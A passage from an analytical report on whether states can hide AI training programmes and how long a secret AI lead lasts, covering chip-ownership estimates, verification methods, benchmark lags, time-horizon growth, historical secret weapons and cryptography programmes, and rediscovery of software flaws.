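of which about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to others. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of this remainder and leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is their rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

The chip figures are probably in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total, which matches a total of 20 million. If so, the limit applies to computing power, and the number of physical chips could be smaller.

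Most of the remainder has an innocent explanation. According to Epoch AI, the unnamed owners include small cloud companies, firms that buy their own chips, government-backed computing projects, and research bodies such as the American national laboratories. But the accounts rest on company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports, and they contain large errors. In April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake in how it subtracted Oracle's chips. The mistake had inflated the "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as the total that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unexplained.

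Smuggling also makes it harder to estimate whether a programme could stay hidden. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000 of these, so more than half of the median estimate is inferred. Trade statistics give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* considers consistent with smuggling. Chips therefore probably went to China, but the gap does not show that the Chinese government has them, since ordinary companies also had good reason to buy them.

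Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't establish who uses it. Epoch AI counts a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company, so if an intelligence agency runs its models on chips rented from Amazon, that computing power is counted as Amazon's. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. These accounts therefore put a much tighter limit on what a country with few chips could be hiding than on what the United States could be hiding.

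### What the verification surveys recommend

Two surveys of how states could check a negotiated AI agreement also consider hidden data centres. Inspectors under such an agreement may get access that an intelligence service working alone would not. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards as the main method, because the supply chain is narrow and secret data centres may be hard to find. They also expect developers to get better at spreading one training run over many sites. If 20 sites of 5,000 chips can do the work of one site of 100,000, a search for one very large building may miss the whole programme.

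In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) prefer to combine several independent methods. They describe six. Three rely on security features in the chips or on devices attached to them, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and public information only as supplements. The hardware methods still need considerable research, and older, undeclared chips would be hard to cover, so for now the search for a hidden site depends mostly on people.

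The surveys disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews work. Scher and Thiergart think they are likely to be effective and point to strong precedents. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. That caution seems right for a covert state programme, whose managers can choose staff for loyalty. Of the six methods, only national intelligence is plainly available to a state acting alone. State B, with no agreement and no inspectors, should assume that it is less likely to detect a hidden programme than either survey suggests.

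### A hidden project with half a million H100-equivalents

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July by a group of forecasters, is the most developed public attempt to estimate what a hidden project could do. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and move their chips into data centres that both can audit. In one branch, somebody cheats by running a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development.

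On computing power alone, the ratio between open research and the hidden project is

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{500{,}000} = 200,$$

so work that takes all the open researchers together one day would take the hidden project 200 days. That overstates the handicap somewhat, since the open researchers would belong to competing companies. Against one of ten equal companies, the hidden project would be 20 times slower. The forecasters conclude that it would progress very slowly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the scenario, reports their estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips and that a cheat with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

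These numbers are less certain than they look. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without leaving unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the size of the project in the story, but it did not account for the chance that somebody detects the effort later. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

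The conclusion depends most on algorithms. Someone can memorise a better training method and carry it to the hidden project, in which case the ratio of 200 no longer describes the gap. The scenario is meant to limit this by letting computing power grow while holding back new algorithms. One critic answered that researchers may still discover and publish a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. If they did, half a million H100-equivalents would be plenty for the hidden project.

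We can also infer little from the scenario about a secret project today. Half a million H100-equivalents would be 0.25% of the world's stock in the scenario, but about 2.5% of the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten counted, and over a third the size of Colossus 2. A hidden cluster of that size would be a serious competitor now. It would be slow by comparison only if the openly known stock grew tenfold while the hidden cluster stayed the same size.

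### Four weapons programmes that stayed hidden

The history of secret weapons programmes provides a rough check on these estimates because it includes failures by well-funded intelligence services.

| Programme | Years hidden | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation | about 16 (1973 to 1989) | Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain |
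| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment | about 9 (1982 to 1991) | After the Gulf War a defector described the equipment, and inspectors photographed lorries taking it away |
| Syria's reactor near Deir ez-Zor | about 6 (2001 to 2007) | Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside the building |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | about 2 (2000 to 2002) | An Iranian opposition group announced it in Washington |

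In every case, the decisive evidence came from people or stolen pictures, though instruments and inspections had often come close. American analysts had picked out the Syrian building in satellite images before 2007 but could not tell that it held a reactor. International inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s without noticing the undeclared work, some of it at the same complex. An anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and Moscow blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn how large the Soviet programme was until Pasechnik told them.

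How long Iran's programme stayed secret depends on what one counts. The building site at Natanz was secret for about two years, but Iran had begun centrifuge work in 1985, so the programme behind it stayed out of public view for about 17. American intelligence may also have known of Natanz before it was publicly revealed. A rival can know about a programme long before the public does, and may prefer not to say so.

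The four cases' average of eight years is an unreliable estimate of how long a covert AI programme would stay hidden, because programmes that rivals caught in the first month rarely become famous and programmes that nobody has ever caught cannot be on the list. The cases show that a state can hide a large and illegal undertaking for years, though a state with a lead in AI may not need that long. In the earlier example, State A's lead of 8 months would have ended well before anybody exposed even Natanz.

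The same cases are a warning against simple arithmetic about informants. Suppose that 500 people understand State A's programme, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that it stays secret is

$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

after one year and about 0.37 after two. But Biopreparat employed some 30,000 people at its peak, and at the same rate about 30 of them would have talked every year. Many did not know what their work was for, and those who did had good reason to fear the consequences or could not leave the country. An assessor should count the people who understand the purpose and could safely reach an outsider, and that number may be a small part of the payroll.

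### What it means to find nothing

Suppose State B has searched for a secret training site in State A and found nothing. If $p$ is the probability that B gave to such a site beforehand, and $d$ is the chance that the search would have found it, the new probability is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Take a prior of 10% and a search that finds 80% of large sites. (Both numbers are illustrative, and Koopmanschap and Barten give no such percentages.) Finding nothing then lowers the probability of a large site to

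$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90} \approx 2.2\%.$$

B has learned a good deal. Now suppose that B was worried about a small site, again at 10%, and that the same search finds only a tenth of those:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90} \approx 9.1\%.$$

B has learned almost nothing, although the search cost just as much and the report on the minister's desk reads the same.

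A satellite search that finds nothing is weak evidence against small sites. It is often taken as reassurance about them because "we looked and found no secret data centres" is true of large and small sites alike. If B starts with a 5% probability for a large site and 5% for a small one, finding nothing lowers the total from 10% to about 5.8%. About four fifths of the remaining probability is for a small site, so B would learn little from another round of the same satellite pictures.

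Repeating a search helps only if the second one could succeed where the first failed. Two independent searches that each find 80% of large sites would bring the probability down to about 0.4%. A second analyst who looks at the same pictures and relies on the same signs adds much less, because they will probably miss the same sites. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend combining satellite images with power records, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still draw an unusual amount of electricity.

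The value of $d$ should also account for the owner's efforts to hide the site. A method that finds 80% of commercial data centres, whose owners publicise them, might find only 40% of sites that a government carefully hides. At 40%, a search that finds nothing lowers the estimated probability of a hidden site only from 10% to about 6.3%, even if the site would be large.

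## Measuring how far ahead a secret system is

Even if State B finds State A's hidden data centre, or learns of A's contract with an AI company, B still does not know whether A's system is better than anyone else's, because outsiders cannot test a secret system. They can estimate how far ahead it could plausibly be by testing the models that companies release and, occasionally, unreleased ones.

### How to compute a lag

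Analysts usually measure the gap between two developers in time. They choose a benchmark, which is a set of test tasks with a common score, and look up when the leader and the follower each first reached a given score $s$. The lag is

$$L(s) = t_{\text{follower}}(s) - t_{\text{leader}}(s).$$

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights became public. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months.

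Both figures are correct. A lag grows daily until the follower's next release and then drops, so any single measurement depends partly on its date, and an average over time is steadier. In May, Epoch AI found that, on its own index of general ability, open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January.

A lag also describes the past, since the 93 days are the time since the leader had the capability the follower has now. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 against Kimi's 337, and nobody will know how long that lead lasted until an open-weight model reaches 368. Extrapolating past lags is risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended the shrinking gap on one popular index and got a gap of zero on 3 December 2026, the day on which Raschka measured 93 days. Dborin's average over 18 benchmarks, which had stayed flat at just under five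 months, was the better guide.

Measuring in months does avoid one problem with scores. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI benchmarks have no proper scale, because one extra point may stand for a small improvement in one place and a huge one in another. So scores of 337 and 368 don't mean that Kimi is 8% less capable. Computing a lag requires only the weaker assumption that two models with the same score are about equally good at the task.

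### Why the lag depends on the task

Even within hacking, how far GLM-5.3 lags behind Western models depends on the test. The Chinese company Zhipu launched the open-weight model in August. On CyberGym, which tests the ability to find flaws in real software, it scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported that it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

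Building a complete, working attack is harder than finding a flaw. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM-5.3 was strong at this too. They describe Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, as the first model that could do it without human help, which suggests a lag of about four months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October.

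In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar spread for slightly older models. The open-weight models lagged by four months on narrow tasks and by seven months on long attacks through simulated networks. An intelligence agency would probably care more about the long attacks.

The measured lag also depends on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the open models' lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't look up. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, which makes the model look closer to the leader than it is. A government that wants to know how far behind a rival's model is should therefore write its own questions and keep them secret.

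Raschka's figure of three months and Barry's of six to seven differ partly because Raschka used an index of general ability, whereas Barry looked only at hacking, where Mythos Preview had just raised the level followers had to reach. They also measured different models at different times. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out almost three weeks after Barry's result, so if it is better at hacking than GLM-5.3, the cybersecurity lag has already shrunk. The two figures are compatible, but their average would not describe the lag in either general ability or hacking.

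### The gap between the United States and China

On present evidence, released Chinese models are three to four months behind American ones in general ability and six to seven months behind in hacking. Many people treat the gap between open and closed models as the gap between the two countries, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* did this with Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), which estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months.

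The open-weight lag would overstate China's lag if a Chinese company sold a closed model that was better than Kimi. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leader, which puts the United States about three months behind China in open-weight models.

CAISI, which tests AI models for the American government, judged that an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The private estimates also put the American models ahead, but CAISI's wording is too general to check how many months ahead they are.

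### Adding the gap between internal and public models

Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. A secret government system may be one of those unreleased models, or may compete with them, so an assessor needs to know how far they are ahead of public ones.

The best evidence comes from the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report, which concluded that none was significantly more capable than the best models that companies had publicly documented by 19 May. The public record therefore took at most 107 days to catch up with a model that METR examined on 1 February, and at most 49 days to catch up with one that it examined on 31 March.

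That range has weaknesses. Companies document some models without selling them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so the public may have waited longer for the capability itself. Any company could also leave the exercise without METR telling the public, so a fifth company could have been far ahead and dropped out without anyone outside knowing.

The gap may have grown since the spring. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still believe that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump at Mythos. With the internal models included, the estimated pace is about 1.9 times the earlier one. The underlying investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), does not establish how many months ahead those models are. Anthropic removed most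 of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. So the company believes it has useful methods that its competitors lack, and tests of released models would not reveal them.

The two gaps add up because the public release date cancels out:

$$t_{\text{open}} - t_{\text{internal}} = (t_{\text{public}} - t_{\text{internal}}) + (t_{\text{open}} - t_{\text{public}}).$$

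Suppose that State A secretly uses a company's internal model two months before its release, which is within METR's range. A's lead over anyone who relies on open-weight models is then

$$2 + 3 = 5 \text{ months}$$

in general ability, and about $2 + 6.5 = 8.5$ months in hacking. The hacking figure is rougher, because METR did not measure the internal gap for hacking separately.

State B may have internal models too. If B's companies use their models for a month before publishing the weights, and B's government has access, A's general lead over B is 4 months rather than 5.

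A can also overestimate its own lead. Suppose A has trained a system that is two months ahead of everything on sale. The companies' internal models may be just as good, so an official who has seen only released models can't tell whether A has a two-month lead or none.

### Turning months into ability

A five-month lead is hard to interpret without knowing what the system can do that others cannot. METR's time horizon is the most useful way to convert months into capability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon of public models was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks.

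If the leader's horizon doubles every $T$ months, a lead of $L$ months multiplies the length of task by

$$R = 2^{L/T}.$$

A seven-month lead multiplies the length of the tasks a model can complete by $2^{7/3.6} \approx 3.9$, and a three-month lead multiplies it by $2^{3/3.6} \approx 1.8$. So if the follower's model can complete six-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, a model seven months ahead can complete tasks of about 23 hours at the same rate. State A's five-month lead in the example gives a factor of 2.6.

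The result depends on the doubling time as much as on the lag. Mozilla converted its 4.4-month lag into a factor of 1.74, using a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag gives a factor of 2.3. A lead of a given length has also become more valuable. Cotra (2026) says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and at that rate a three-month lead was worth a factor of only about 1.4.

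Individual models' time horizons are very uncertain, so dividing one by another is a less reliable way to measure a lead than using the lag and the doubling time. Cotra reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time is much steadier. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing the 3.6-month doubling time by 10% either way means that a seven-month lead corresponds to a time horizon between 3.4 and 4.5 times as long. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling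 time.

There is more doubt about whether the factor applies outside the tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

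Slower growth matters more here than short horizons do, because $R$ depends only on the growth rate. If the horizon on real intelligence work doubled every eight months (an invented figure), a seven-month lead would give a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.9. METR's rate seems reasonable for a secret system that writes software or searches it for flaws, since a computer can check the results. I expect the factor to be smaller for a system that advises on strategy, but nobody has measured it.

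### Computing power as a separate indicator

The lag method also works for hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The leading data centres had roughly Horinger's capacity in mid-2024, so by this measure China is more than two years behind in hardware, compared with three or four months in models.

Horinger may be even less useful than its size suggests. Analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, and these speeds don't reflect the quality of the software. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of a DeepSeek model.

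Chinese developers can stay close despite this because they do not depend on Huawei alone. They can also use smuggled chips, the outputs of American models, and computing power rented abroad. A count of data centres inside China therefore understates what they can use, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

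China's domestic chip production will not close the hardware gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, as Huawei, and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplied together, these give Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power. By 2028 Nvidia should have 11 times as much memory and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for about 100 times the output. Imports could narrow the gap much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

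Computing power also limits how widely a state can use a model it already has, so RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) treats the gap in models and the gap in computing power separately. If states A and B have the same model, the lag between their models is zero, but if A has 14 times as many chips, it can search 14 times as much software for flaws in a week.

A state without the leading companies' chips and staff is therefore unlikely to be ahead in general ability. Stealing a model would bring it level with the victim at best. It could get ahead with a much better training method, but its researchers would be competing with people who already have the best internal models. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounts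 for most of the increase. A lead in a narrow task is much more believable, especially where the state has data that no company can get, such as intercepted phone calls.

### Using one lag for every capability

The usual mistake is to take a single overall lag and apply it to a capability that has its own. Suppose that a minister in State B reads that open-weight models are three months behind, and has to judge a secret system that A uses to break into networks. The minister concludes that A can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as B can with a downloaded model. With the 8.5 months from the hacking example, the factor is

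$$2^{8.5/3.6} \approx 5.1.$$

The 8.5-month figure can also be too high. If A's system only finds flaws and does not exploit them, the CyberGym scores suggest that open-weight models may already match the best released ones, which would eliminate most of the 8.5 months.

The lag differs from task to task, even among peaceful ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, compared with four for general ability. Many tasks that interest a military, such as guiding a swarm of drones through jamming, have no public benchmark. For those tasks, an assessor should report that nobody has measured the lag and give a wide range, rather than use the three-month figure from a chart about chatbots.

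## Estimating how long a secret lead lasts

The lags in the previous section give a first estimate of how long a lead lasts, but they come from models that companies had already announced or released. A secret lead can end sooner if a rival steals the system instead of developing its own. It can also last longer, because rivals cannot learn from a system they have never seen. An assessor therefore has to consider how and how soon each particular lead could end.

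### Five ways to lose a lead

Rivals may reach the same capability through their own work, however well State A guards its secret. This tends to happen sooner when many people are working on the same problem with similar tools.

Theft gives a rival the capability itself, such as a model's weights or the description of a software flaw. It can happen on the first day as easily as in the eighth month, and the government with the lead may never notice.

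A rival can also copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers, a method called distillation. The rival cannot do this with an internal model, but if A has borrowed a company's unreleased model, the rival can distil it once the company starts selling it.

Researchers who change jobs take less with them than a thief would, but nobody can make them forget which training methods worked and, just as usefully, which ones failed after months of work. That knowledge speeds up the new employer's work but doesn't end the lead at once.

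Finally, rivals may learn only that something is possible, but they can then put their best people on it without worrying that the money will be wasted. AI has made this kind of imitation very quick for software flaws. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before a public patch existed. If that is typical, one careless remark could be enough for A to lose the secrecy of a flaw.

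### How three famous leads ended

In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed that two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Until then somebody had to deliver the key, which was slow and risky. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks wrote a classified paper in 1973 that contained what was essentially RSA, now one of the best-known encryption methods, according to Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson added a way for two people to agree on a key in public. (NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* divides the credit differently and gives Ellis the 1973 system.)

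Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman in California published the general idea and a method much like Williamson's in 1976. Three researchers at MIT found RSA in 1977. None of them knew of the British work, so independent rediscovery ended GCHQ's lead. GCHQ said nothing until December 1997, when it began to publish the old papers, and Diffie accepted its claim to parallel invention, as Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports.

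GCHQ's lead was about six years for the general idea, four for RSA and two for Williamson's method. The secrecy lasted 27 years but gave Britain no lead for the last 20. As far as is publicly known, GCHQ never used RSA while it alone had it, partly because the computers of the time were too slow.

In the second case, the lead lasted much longer. Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by encrypting many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Patterns in how the encrypted versions differ then reveal information about the key. A team at IBM knew of the method by 1974, while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the American national standard in 1977. The NSA knew of it too. Coppersmith's *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* later described the safeguards the team had built in, which meant that an attacker would need to have more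 than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen text encrypted.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, independently worked out differential cryptanalysis in the late 1980s. Gilmore (1990), in *Adi Shamir and Eli Biham reveal "Differential Cryptanalysis"*, called its unveiling the biggest news of that August's Crypto '90 conference. The method broke weakened versions of DES and several other ciphers, but using it against full DES was harder than trying every key. IBM and the NSA had been about 16 years ahead, probably in part because few academics worked on ciphers in the 1970s.

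The design of DES contained a clue to the secret. Biham and Shamir noticed that the cipher was surprisingly resistant to their attack and that small changes to its design made it much weaker. A state that protects its own networks against a flaw only it knows about may give its rivals a similar clue.

The American atomic monopoly began with the first test on 16 July 1945 and ended with the Soviet test on 29 August 1949, a little over four years later. Theft played a large part in ending it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and Soviet scientists built their first bomb as a close copy. They also knew from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked. But they still had to find uranium and build reactors, so historians usually credit the spies with saving only a year or two.

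The Soviet Union therefore had the design a month before the American lead began. Stolen model weights are a finished product that will run on ordinary AI chips, so a lead in AI might last only days or weeks after such a theft. A thief who steals only the training methods is more like the Soviet Union, because they still need chips, electricity and time to train a model.

The leader may also misjudge when a rival will catch up. In July 1949 American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, nearly four years later than it did.

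### What lists of past races leave out

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six strategically important technology races: the fission bomb, the fusion bomb, satellites, human spaceflight, intercontinental missiles, and missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. The gap between the first state and the second ranged from less than a month, for human spaceflight in 1961, to about five years, for missiles with several warheads. The gap was about a year or less in four of the six races.

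A year may be shorter than the normal technological lead, because all six cases are races between the United States and the Soviet Union in which each country was spending heavily to match the other. Leads last longer when rivals are unable or unwilling to compete. The United States had a stealth attack aircraft in service in 1983, for example, and no rival fielded a stealth aircraft for more than 30 years.

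All six technologies are also hard to hide once they work, because other countries can detect a nuclear test or a satellite. As with the hidden weapons programmes, the record omits both the secrets agencies are still keeping and the leads too short to become famous. The known cases could therefore make the typical lead look either too long or too short, and an assessor cannot calculate the correction.

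The cases are more useful for showing what to ask about a new lead: how many capable people outside the programme are working on the same problem, and whether a thief would get something that works immediately. In AI today there are many such people, and a thief might well get something that works immediately.

### Secret software flaws, 2017 to 2026

The best statistics on how long secrets last come from software. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no repair exists. In 2017 RAND studied more than 200 zero-days and the programs that exploited them, all obtained from a private source. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) reports that a flaw remained unknown to the public for 6.9 years on average, and that outsiders rediscovered about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years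 and a quarter lasted more than 9.5, according to Infowarrior's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits*, a mailing-list summary of the study.

The two headline figures do not describe a single constant rate. If rediscovery at 5.7% a year were the only way for a flaw to become public, and the rate never changed, the average flaw would last

$$\frac{1}{0.057} \approx 17.5 \text{ years},$$

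two and a half times as long as RAND found. Herr and Ablon warn that the rediscovery rate depends strongly on the length of time examined, so an assessor should not derive one figure from the other.

People disputed the figures at the time. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quoted an executive at Exodus, a company that had supplied a Firefox flaw to a police customer. He put the average life of a flaw closer to one year, with a maximum of three. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that the sample was small and possibly unusual. RAND had also measured how often flaws became public, whereas a government mostly needs to know how often a rival agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret.

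AI has since made RAND's figures unreliable for any software that many people examine. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for Linux, the operating system on most servers, described the change in a comment that Willison (2026) republished in April. The Linux security team had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, but by 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. It was also getting duplicate reports every day, with different people finding the same flaw, which had never happened before.

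In May, Tarreau (2026) proposed in *Documentation* that anyone who finds a Linux bug with AI's help must treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. The rule is now in the Linux kernel documentation. Developers may delay repairing an undisclosed flaw by seven days, or by 14 in exceptional cases (Antipov, 2026, *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности*). A reported flaw therefore normally stays secret for no more than a week or two.

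Separate teams also find the same flaws in other software. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and that another firm, Wiz, found the flaw independently.

AI can also remove a large number of flaws at once. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November, reported that one run of the company's system had confirmed 948 flaws in Linux and written repairs for them. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a machine take fuller control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. If an agency had been saving some of the others for later use, it may have lost them all in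 the same week.

That third is the nearest thing to an up-to-date rediscovery rate, but it comes from a single search of one heavily examined program and does not give a rate per year. Nobody seems to have repeated RAND's study. To see how much the answer matters, suppose that rediscovery has risen from 5.7% a year to 5.7% a month. (The new rate is only an illustration.) Of 100 secret flaws, the number that others find within a year rises from about 6 to

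$$100 \times (1 - 0.943^{12}) \approx 51.$$

RAND's figures may still be roughly right for systems that few outsiders can obtain and study, such as the control software of a particular power plant.

A flaw can remain useful after it becomes public, because organisations take time to install patches. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to deal with the flaws Mythos had found. In November, outages hit Microsoft, the NSA and others, apparently because rushed patches broke things. A state that loses exclusive knowledge of a flaw may therefore go on using it for months against organisations that are slow to patch, although others can use it too.

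*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, July 2026) reports research by the security firm VulnCheck, which found that attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws that AI had discovered. This is reassuring about crime, but it is little help in estimating how long a spy agency's secrets last, because VulnCheck can count only the attacks that somebody notices.

### A secret reconstructed from public numbers

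Some secrets end because somebody works them out from what their owner has published. An American standard for digital signatures, adopted in 2000, contains mathematical curves that the NSA generated from starting numbers called seeds. The NSA didn't explain the seeds, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a hidden weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that an NSA employee named Jerry Solinas had derived them from a joke, perhaps a sentence asking for a pay rise.

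In October 2026 an internal Claude model worked out the real origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator that someone at the NSA had started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result by writing his own version of the program, which produced the published seeds. He could not explain why the NSA had skipped about half the valid seeds the program produced.

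The discovery makes a hidden weakness much less plausible. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and Valsorda generously assumed that the NSA could have picked any of the first 16 valid seeds from each. That gives

$$63{,}000{,}000 \times 16 \approx 1 \text{ billion} \approx 2^{30}$$

choices, whereas the best-known theory of how the NSA might have cheated required about 2⁷⁰.

The number was small enough that a computer could have searched those start times years ago if anyone had thought of the right method, but people had been trying to guess the joke. Old secrets of this kind are now less safe than their age suggests, because a model can quickly try ideas that nobody had bothered with. The case is weak evidence of how long a well-guarded capability would stay secret, though, because the seeds had been public all along and a model cannot reconstruct a system that has left no public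 trace.

### How well AI companies can stop theft

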